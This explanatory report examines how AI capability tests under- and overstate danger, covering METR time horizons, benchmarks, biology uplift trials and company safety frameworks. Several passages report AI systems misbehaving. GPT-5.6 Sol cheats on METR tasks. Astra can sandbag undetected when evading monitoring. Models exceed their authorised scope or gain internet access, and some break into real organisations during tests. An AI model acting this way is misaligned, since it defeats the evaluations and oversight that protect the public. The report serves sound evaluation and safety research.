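Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested Astra and four other models on 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026, nearly all of them from Paul Erdős. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

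Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and variations in the harness, and it solved three more.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution | Solved in the official run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | Yes |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | No |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | No |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | No |

Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so none would have fit within the official limit. That suggests the larger budget mattered more than the repeated attempts, although Epoch also changed the harness and so can't separate its effect from the budget's. All the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. About eleven times the spending produced only two and a half times as many solutions.

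Epoch made 172 attempts on the remaining problems without solving any. It tried most of them two to five times, which is too few to rule out that Astra could solve a particular one. If Astra could solve a problem one time in three, it would still fail twice in a row 44% of the time and five times in a row 13% of the time.

The scores may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. However, more elaborate harnesses do not always help. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the paper on the benchmark, mentions a similar test in which neither a richer harness nor an offline library of mathematics papers improved on a basic agent.

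Adamczewski and Bloom argue for a fixed protocol on the grounds that companies announce successes and not failures, so nobody knows how many attempts an announced proof took. Such a proof still shows that the model can solve the problem, but not how often or at what cost.

Sometimes a capability goes unnoticed because nobody has asked a model to do the task. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems. The blogger Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two publicly available models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, then proved one of the same results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Those models could probably have done so before anyone tried, although the later users had the advantage of knowing that an AI system could solve the problem.

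### A model of tests that only err downwards

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a mathematical account of dangerous-capability testing as the estimation of a lower bound. They place danger on a single scale, with harder tests detecting higher levels, and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. A function r(y) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level y. If the true level is yₜ, the chance that the estimate is no higher than some level y is

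exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to yₜ.

This is the chance that every test between those two levels misses.

Suppose the sensitivity is the same everywhere, at r per unit of danger, and a model is d units past a threshold that matters. The chance that the tests reveal this is 1 − e^(−rd). With r = 1, the chance is 63% at one unit past the threshold and 95% at three. If the tests are half as sensitive, the chance doesn't reach 95% until the model is six units past. The estimate also falls short of the true level by about 1/r on average, so halving the sensitivity doubles the average shortfall.

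In practice, tests are unlikely to be equally sensitive at every level of danger. If testers have many tests for moderate dangers and few for severe ones, their estimate falls further behind the actual danger as models improve. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend balancing investment between tests near the current estimated frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They expect uncertainty about the pace of progress and competition between AI companies to make this difficult.

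The model assumes that a test for a level of danger above the true one always comes back negative, so its estimate can never be too high. Real tests sometimes break this assumption, because an AI system can pass without having the skill the test is supposed to measure.

### METR's time horizons and scores that may be too high

METR's time horizons, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, have this problem. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in its set, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. A horizon of five hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take an expert five hours, not that the model works for five hours.

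In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its usual harness. Cheating here means exploiting flaws in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. The METR (2026) report gives three estimates, depending on how the cheating attempts are counted.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
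|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as success includes tasks that Sol did not solve as intended, so that estimate is probably much too high. Counting it as failure could make the estimate too low, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

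METR also warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and the estimates become uncertain well before that. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, discusses the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the task set contains few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long people would need for them. The lower end of such an interval is a better lower bound than the point estimate.

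How models compare also depends on the success rate METR chooses. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which gives values from METR's data file, lists a 50% horizon of 12.0 hours for Opus 4.6, about twice GPT-5.2's 5.9 hours. At an 80% success rate, their horizons were almost the same, at about 70 and 66 minutes. The 50% figure is more useful for judging what a model might achieve with repeated attempts, and the 80% figure for deciding whether to rely on it unsupervised.

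METR has revised its time horizon estimates both up and down. In January, METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks and new testing software, which cut the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% but raised GPT-5's by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. In March, it corrected its modelling assumptions, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). If the horizons were strict lower bounds, better measurement would never have reduced them.

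Even an accurate time horizon can be a misleading measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

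Success on METR's tasks also doesn't guarantee similar success in ordinary research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The 50% horizon on this work was therefore probably about three hours at most, much shorter than METR's 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a model released eight months earlier. However, the tasks and models differ, and the success rates are OpenAI's own estimates.

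In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's measure and the forecasts built on it greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can mark them. This is a good reason not to treat a 12-hour horizon as a prediction about 12-hour jobs, but a weaker objection to treating it as evidence of what a model can do when someone sets the task up well. Some of the difference between METR's results and performance at work may be an elicitation gap, since agents at work may lack context that METR's tasks provide.

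METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When the models designed new AI tests, METR's researchers scored the tests and considered none of them useful.

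### How quickly results go out of date

People often use a test result for one model at one time to judge what AI can do now. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, the pace Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart, a three-month-old result understates the best current model's time horizon by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7. After six months the factor is 2.8, and after a year it is 8. With a doubling time of seven months, close to the pace Cotra gives for 2019 to 2025, the factors are 1.3, 1.8 and 3.3.

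This correction applies to claims about the best available AI. The tested model does not improve as the result ages, although better harnesses can raise its score by narrowing the elicitation gap. The correction also concerns task length, and a model that can do tasks 1.7 times as long isn't necessarily 1.7 times as dangerous. For a three-month-old result, the correction is small compared with the uncertainty in a single measurement, since the top of Opus 4.6's interval is about twelve times the bottom. But as long as models keep improving, age biases every estimate in the same direction, so averaging more old results does not remove the error.

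The pace may have increased as well. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) summarises a METR investigation published on 5 November. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and identified three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Tests of public models don't measure unreleased ones, so even a result published today may understate what the best existing model can do.

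All 68 conjectures in the mathematics benchmark were open in August, and Astra's official score was two. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The 17 include solutions from outside Epoch, many of them from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs, so they don't measure how much Astra's official score understated its ability. But the score was a poor guide to which of these problems would still be open two months later.

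Academic papers are especially prone to this problem. *Frontier Lag* examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models between 2022 and early 2026, and scored the models on Epoch's Capabilities Index, a combined measure on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, a gap about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

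The 10.45-point gap may be too high, because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave the date of testing, and the researchers had to estimate many of the other dates. The median gap was 3.52 points among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index. But those papers may come from more careful researchers who chose newer models, so the typical gap could lie between the two figures.

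Readers often can't make the correction themselves. *Frontier Lag* estimates that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Among full papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. On ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on its reasoning setting, so a paper that doesn't report the setting may omit much of what determined its result. However, *Frontier Lag* did not repeat any of the tests, and a newer model with better elicitation might still fail some of the tasks that older ones failed.

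## Early warnings that later evidence weakened

METR lowered some of its time horizon estimates when it corrected them, so early figures can be too high as well as too low. Later evidence has weakened other early warnings much more, and these are the best argument against always assuming that the truth is worse than the first report.

### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) claimed that AI drove 80% of the ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of its four authors were affiliated with MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a security company.

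The researchers had records of 2,811 attacks and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" groups. The paper lists eight such groups, and their attacks add up to exactly 2,272, so the researchers seem to have counted every attack by these groups, whether or not it involved AI. LockBit, the largest group, carried out 815 of the attacks. If it had used AI in 5% of them, the count should have included only about 41.

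The evidence that these groups used AI was also weak. For LockBit and three other groups, which together account for 75% of the 2,272 attacks, the paper cites advisories from the US government's cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025), writing for the security firm Socket, points out that none of these advisories mention AI. Without the four groups, the paper's 81% figure would fall to about 20%. For a fifth group, the paper cites a web page warning that the group was poised to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period the paper covers.

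Criticism peaked in late October 2025. According to Techzine, specialists questioned how the researchers had determined that AI was involved. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote, in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, that firms that help victims respond to attacks see the familiar causes, such as stolen login details and unpatched devices. Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, mocked the paper's methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

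Beaumont's evidence concerns how attackers get in. It can't rule out that some gangs used AI to write phishing emails or code, so the true share is unknown and may not be close to zero.

Treating the paper's count as a lower bound would have made the error worse. Many victims keep quiet about ransomware, so a reader might reasonably assume that the records include only half of all attacks, and double the count from 2,272 to 4,544. That would double the mislabelled attacks as well as the correctly labelled ones. Removing the four groups whose sources don't mention AI before doubling would give 1,130, but even that figure would include every attack by the other four groups, whether or not it used AI.

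### AI and biology: high test scores, few successes in the laboratory

The concern that AI could help people make biological weapons rested on better evidence. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post published by METR (2026). In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. OpenAI made a similar decision about its ChatGPT agent in July. Both decisions were *precautionary classifications*, which treat a danger threshold as crossed because nobody can rule it out.

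A model's high score on written questions doesn't show that a novice could use its help in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether novices could, run between June and August 2025 with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

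In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result before it was known.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
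| Median forecast, everyone | 27% | 12% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 40% | 30% |

This result may mean that the early alarm was stronger than the evidence justified. Four of the 77 people using AI succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13% for the true success rate. That is strong evidence against the median forecast of 27%, at least for novices given eight weeks and these models. The virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated success the most, although there were only 17 of them.

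The forecasters changed their view of the danger only modestly. Parry and colleagues had also asked them to estimate the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the result, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 did not change their estimate.

Alternatively, the trial may itself be weak early evidence, because so few people finished that it provided only a weak comparison of the two groups. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

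More detailed measures favoured the AI group. More of its members succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success or more than doubled it. This analysis also deserves less weight than the measure the researchers registered in advance, though several versions of the statistical model gave similar pooled estimates.

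Later work suggests that poor advice from the models was part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reexamined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials for the DNA task, yet only 12 completed it, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main barrier. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 41% succeeded, compared with 21% of the 56. According to the reanalysis, mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models do not make.

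The 41% probably exaggerates what better advice alone would have achieved, because people who chose correctly despite poor advice may already have been more able. The reanalysis also did not give a 2026 model to new novices. Nobody appears to have published a comparable randomised trial that does, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described such studies as future work. One reason may be the money and time required. According to METR, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

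Benchmarks offer some indirect evidence about newer models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology test questions are no longer informative, but that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real risks. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters, after seeing the trial's result, expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated it in 2026. Their earlier forecast was too high, and this one may be too low.

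The trial is good evidence against the prediction that mid-2025 models would greatly help novices. It does not show that the classifications were unnecessary. The companies had claimed only that they could not rule out the danger, and the trial cannot rule it out either, because it would usually miss a doubling in the odds of success. It also tested only novices, so it can't show how much AI helps trained scientists.

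In February 2019 OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2, a model that generates text, because it feared that people would use the full version for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The lack of strong evidence weakened the warning but did not refute it, since AI-written text is hard to recognise and the public did not have the full model until then.

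### A coding test with errors in both directions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, most of them bug reports. A model writes a fix for each one, and automatic tests check whether it works. OpenAI, which had created the set from a larger benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

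OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features it left out. The faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them and solved the rest would score about 84%. These faults therefore probably explain part of the apparent slowdown in progress at around 81%.

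The same audit found a reason scores were too high. The problems are public, and for some tasks every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem, so the models had seen at least some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If it solved all 31 from memory, they would add about six points to its score. Memory may also have helped with problems that had no faults, so the total effect is unknown.

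The faulty tests favored models that had memorized the original code. When a test requires a function name that the description doesn't give, a capable model can write a correct fix and fail, while a less capable one that remembers the original code can pass. A score of 80% on such a benchmark is neither a lower nor an upper bound on coding ability, and scores may rank two models in the wrong order. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

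### Why early figures come out too high

Early evidence gives a lower bound when the cases are true, the unit stays the same, and further search can only add cases. The table shows which of these conditions each cause of overstatement breaks.

| Cause | Example | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | Ransomware attacks counted without evidence that AI played a part | The cases are true |
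| Loose definitions | "AI-enabled" describes a group, but the headline was about attacks | The unit stays the same |
| Contaminated tests | Models solving coding problems they had seen in training | The cases are true |
| Interested sources | A security company helping to write a paper about a security threat | None directly, but it makes the other causes more likely |

The ransomware headline also failed the condition that further searching can only raise the figure, because it was a percentage. If researchers had found another 1,000 attacks by groups that did not use AI, the share would have fallen from 81% to 60%, while the number by groups that did would have stayed at 2,272.

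Kaur's formula shows that contamination matters because passing a test is close to proof of capability only when an incapable model would rarely pass. If a capable model passes 80% of the time and an incapable one 1% of the time, one success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 80. If an incapable model passes 40% of the time because it has memorized the answer, one success only doubles those odds.

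A source with a stake in a figure may overstate or understate it. Safe Security had a commercial reason to find that AI threats were widespread, while Anthropic had reasons both to emphasise and to play down what Claude did for GTG-1002. Such interests are a reason to check a figure, but they don't prove it wrong. Outsiders discredited the ransomware paper's figure by opening the advisories it cited and finding that they did not mention AI.

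## Company rules that act when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

AI companies make precautionary classifications, like Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, under their *safety frameworks*, documents that list the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards each one requires. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve of these documents in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

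### How a score becomes a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, *High* and *Critical*, for each of three areas, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

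OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which can conclude that the model has reached that level, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials. OpenAI's top leadership can reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

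The testers try to get as much out of the model as a capable attacker would, using its highest settings, the best available harness and a version that rarely refuses. But the framework treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account but does not say how much allowance it makes. If a model scored just below an indicative threshold, the framework would allow OpenAI either to clear it or to study it in more depth.

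The lower-bound wording may change. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the change as a rewrite. The new version had apparently not appeared by early November, so the current wording seems to stand for now. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, still linked to the 2025 version, and the posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November don't include a new one.

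### Safety margins and repeated tests

A company can also allow for tests that understate a model's capabilities by setting an alert threshold below the dangerous level. Google DeepMind's early-warning tests set this threshold low enough to flag a model that might reach the dangerous level before the next round of testing. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the dangerous level.

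The margin a company needs depends on how often it tests. In its first framework, in 2024, Google aimed to run new tests at every sixfold increase in *effective compute* (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In its 2025 versions, Google commits to regular testing but sets no fixed thresholds or intervals. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Its current policy, version 3.0, in effect since February 2026, relies on Risk Reports that Anthropic plans to publish every three to six months.

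If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they grow 1.7-fold between tests three months apart and 2.8-fold between tests six months apart. An alert threshold based on time horizons would have to be lower than the dangerous level by at least the growth expected between tests, and lower still to allow for the elicitation gap.

### Acting on an upper estimate

One proposal would replace these informal allowances with a calculation. The developer forecasts how capable the model might prove after release, when outsiders have had more time, more money and better tools to elicit its abilities. From that forecast, the developer takes the *95% upper estimate*, the level that the model has only a 5% chance of exceeding. If that estimate is above the danger threshold, the developer applies the stricter safeguards, even if the model's measured score is well below the threshold.

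Suppose a model scores 40 on a test and the danger threshold is 60. With earlier models, further elicitation raised scores by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15. If these gains follow a normal distribution, the upper estimate is 40 + 10 + 1.645 × 15, or about 75, so the developer must act. A rule based on the measured score would not require action. If the standard deviation were 5, the upper estimate would be about 58, which is below the threshold.

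The upper-estimate rule has the advantage of rewarding good testing. A record of poor elicitation makes the forecast higher and less certain, so a developer has to test well to be cleared. Under a rule that uses the measured score, a developer can be cleared by testing badly.

Developers would need a record of how much earlier scores rose, and they mostly don't have one. Supporters think developers could build it by measuring what, say, $1 million of elicitation achieves and predicting what ten or a hundred times as much would add. That works only if the gains follow a regular pattern. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that they sometimes don't, since a much larger budget brought only three more mathematical solutions, while a change of harness greatly raised its scores on puzzle games, which nobody could have predicted from the mathematical results.

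OpenAI's framework already mentions an upper estimate for one situation, *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. It suggests either finding a way to elicit the model's real ability or using a conservative upper bound. This could soon matter in practice because, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI's findings come largely from tests of that kind, and it reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall.

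### Claude Opus 4: stricter safeguards without proof

Precautionary classification in effect uses two cutoffs, one low enough to rule the danger out and one high enough to confirm it. A model that scores between them gets the stricter safeguards even though nobody has shown it is dangerous. Weaker tests push the cutoffs further apart, so a company with poor tests should end up taking precautions more often.

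Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it said the model's knowledge of biological, chemical and similar weapons had improved so much that the company could no longer clearly rule out the danger, as it had for every earlier model. Anthropic added filters that detect and block help with such weapons, and it strengthened its protections against theft of the model's weights. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without these measures because it had judged that model to be below the level of concern.

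The later trial with novices was too small to show whether the measures were necessary. A precautionary classification is hard to prove wrong because doing so requires ruling out the dangerous capability, which the company could not do when it made the classification.

### OpenAI's cyber levels: from High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. This designation was also a precaution. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards with each later release and rated GPT-5.6 Sol, released before Astra, as High.

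On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had Critical cyber capabilities. The evidence was expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, which showed large advances in coding and hacking. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent. It also said it would ask government agencies and outside safety organisations to test Astra.

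By 1 September the evidence was much stronger. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra still did far better than Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. OpenAI then named Astra its first Critical model.

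The August decision was based on what OpenAI's tests could not rule out, and the September decision on what Astra had done in tests. The precaution therefore turned out to be justified within 25 days, at least on OpenAI's own evidence.

The change of level had less effect than the framework suggests. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI should halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused much but not all of its work on Astra in August. It rated Astra Critical in the same post that called its safeguards sufficient for release, so the halt clause never visibly applied. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it apparently did not.

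OpenAI released Astra two days later, so its highest alert level led to a delay of weeks and restrictions on use. According to *Path to Astra*, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get banned hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. At first, OpenAI limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before internal use.

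### What escalation delayed

Six decisions in 2026 delayed a model, a training run or a series of tests. OpenAI's pauses affected *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well.

| What stopped | Who decided | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Claude Fable 5 | US Department of Commerce, then Anthropic | 18 days, from 12 to 30 June |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | OpenAI | Two weeks |
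| OpenAI's largest planned training run | OpenAI | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic's outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Anthropic | Several weeks |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | 11 days, until 1 October |
| The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI | Shelved |

OpenAI attributed its August slowdown to the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra. It resumed the largest run once new security requirements were in place, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments. The monitoring it now requires may be a greater burden over time than the pauses. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, although the figure varies a lot between types of work.

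The September pause began after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a separate review and had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

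Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The delay affected only that model, since OpenAI published safety information on a sibling, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests after finding that its models had broken into real organisations during them. While the tests were paused, the company had fewer ways of learning what its models could do.

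Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 because of a government order, not a company rule. It launched the model on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered it to block access for all foreign nationals, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of the model's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for everyone.

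The order ended on 30 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to tell Anthropic it no longer needed a licence. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had worked with the department and a government testing centre on a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter was probably a condition for lifting the controls, although *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

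Anthropic argues that the suspension was a false alarm. Its tests found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same software flaws, so suspending Fable 5 would have done little to hinder attackers. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the report describes no outside check of its tests. The government also faced the usual problem that a first successful way around a safeguard gives only a lower bound on what the safeguard lets through. In June, nobody could be sure that the technique would not reveal more.

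Stricter safeguards also have drawbacks that last after a suspension ends. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that Anthropic deliberately gave Fable 5 a wide safety margin that blocks some harmless requests, and that the new filter flags legitimate coding work more often than before. OpenAI likewise expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. The company acknowledges in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the limits will stop some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

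Anthropic has since proposed a shared scale for rating how severe a bypass is, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Companies and governments could use the scale to decide in advance which findings justify withdrawing a model and which need only a better filter.

### Weak all-clears and vague precautions

Some critics think companies clear their models too easily. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on most of the company's biology tests. OpenAI rated it below High, saying only that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. It did not explain what result would have led to a High rating. Anthropic did not say how it had decided that Sonnet 4, unlike Opus 4, was below the level of concern.

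Weak elicitation can make such all-clears less reliable. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 from its predecessor, but METR had already got 0.51 from that predecessor. Google DeepMind's score on its one test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when it allowed for several attempts. Both examples show that an all-clear may depend on choices that outsiders often cannot see, though neither shows that the models were dangerous.

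Other critics say the rules are so vague that a company can apply or drop them as it likes. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and none scored above 25% on defining how much risk the company will accept. The scores measure the documents, not what the companies do, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 revision.

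That revision is the critics' best example. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, it dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only let a less careful one overtake it. But the change makes the precaution depend on how close the competition is, and competition is likely to be closest when several companies are approaching the same dangerous capability.

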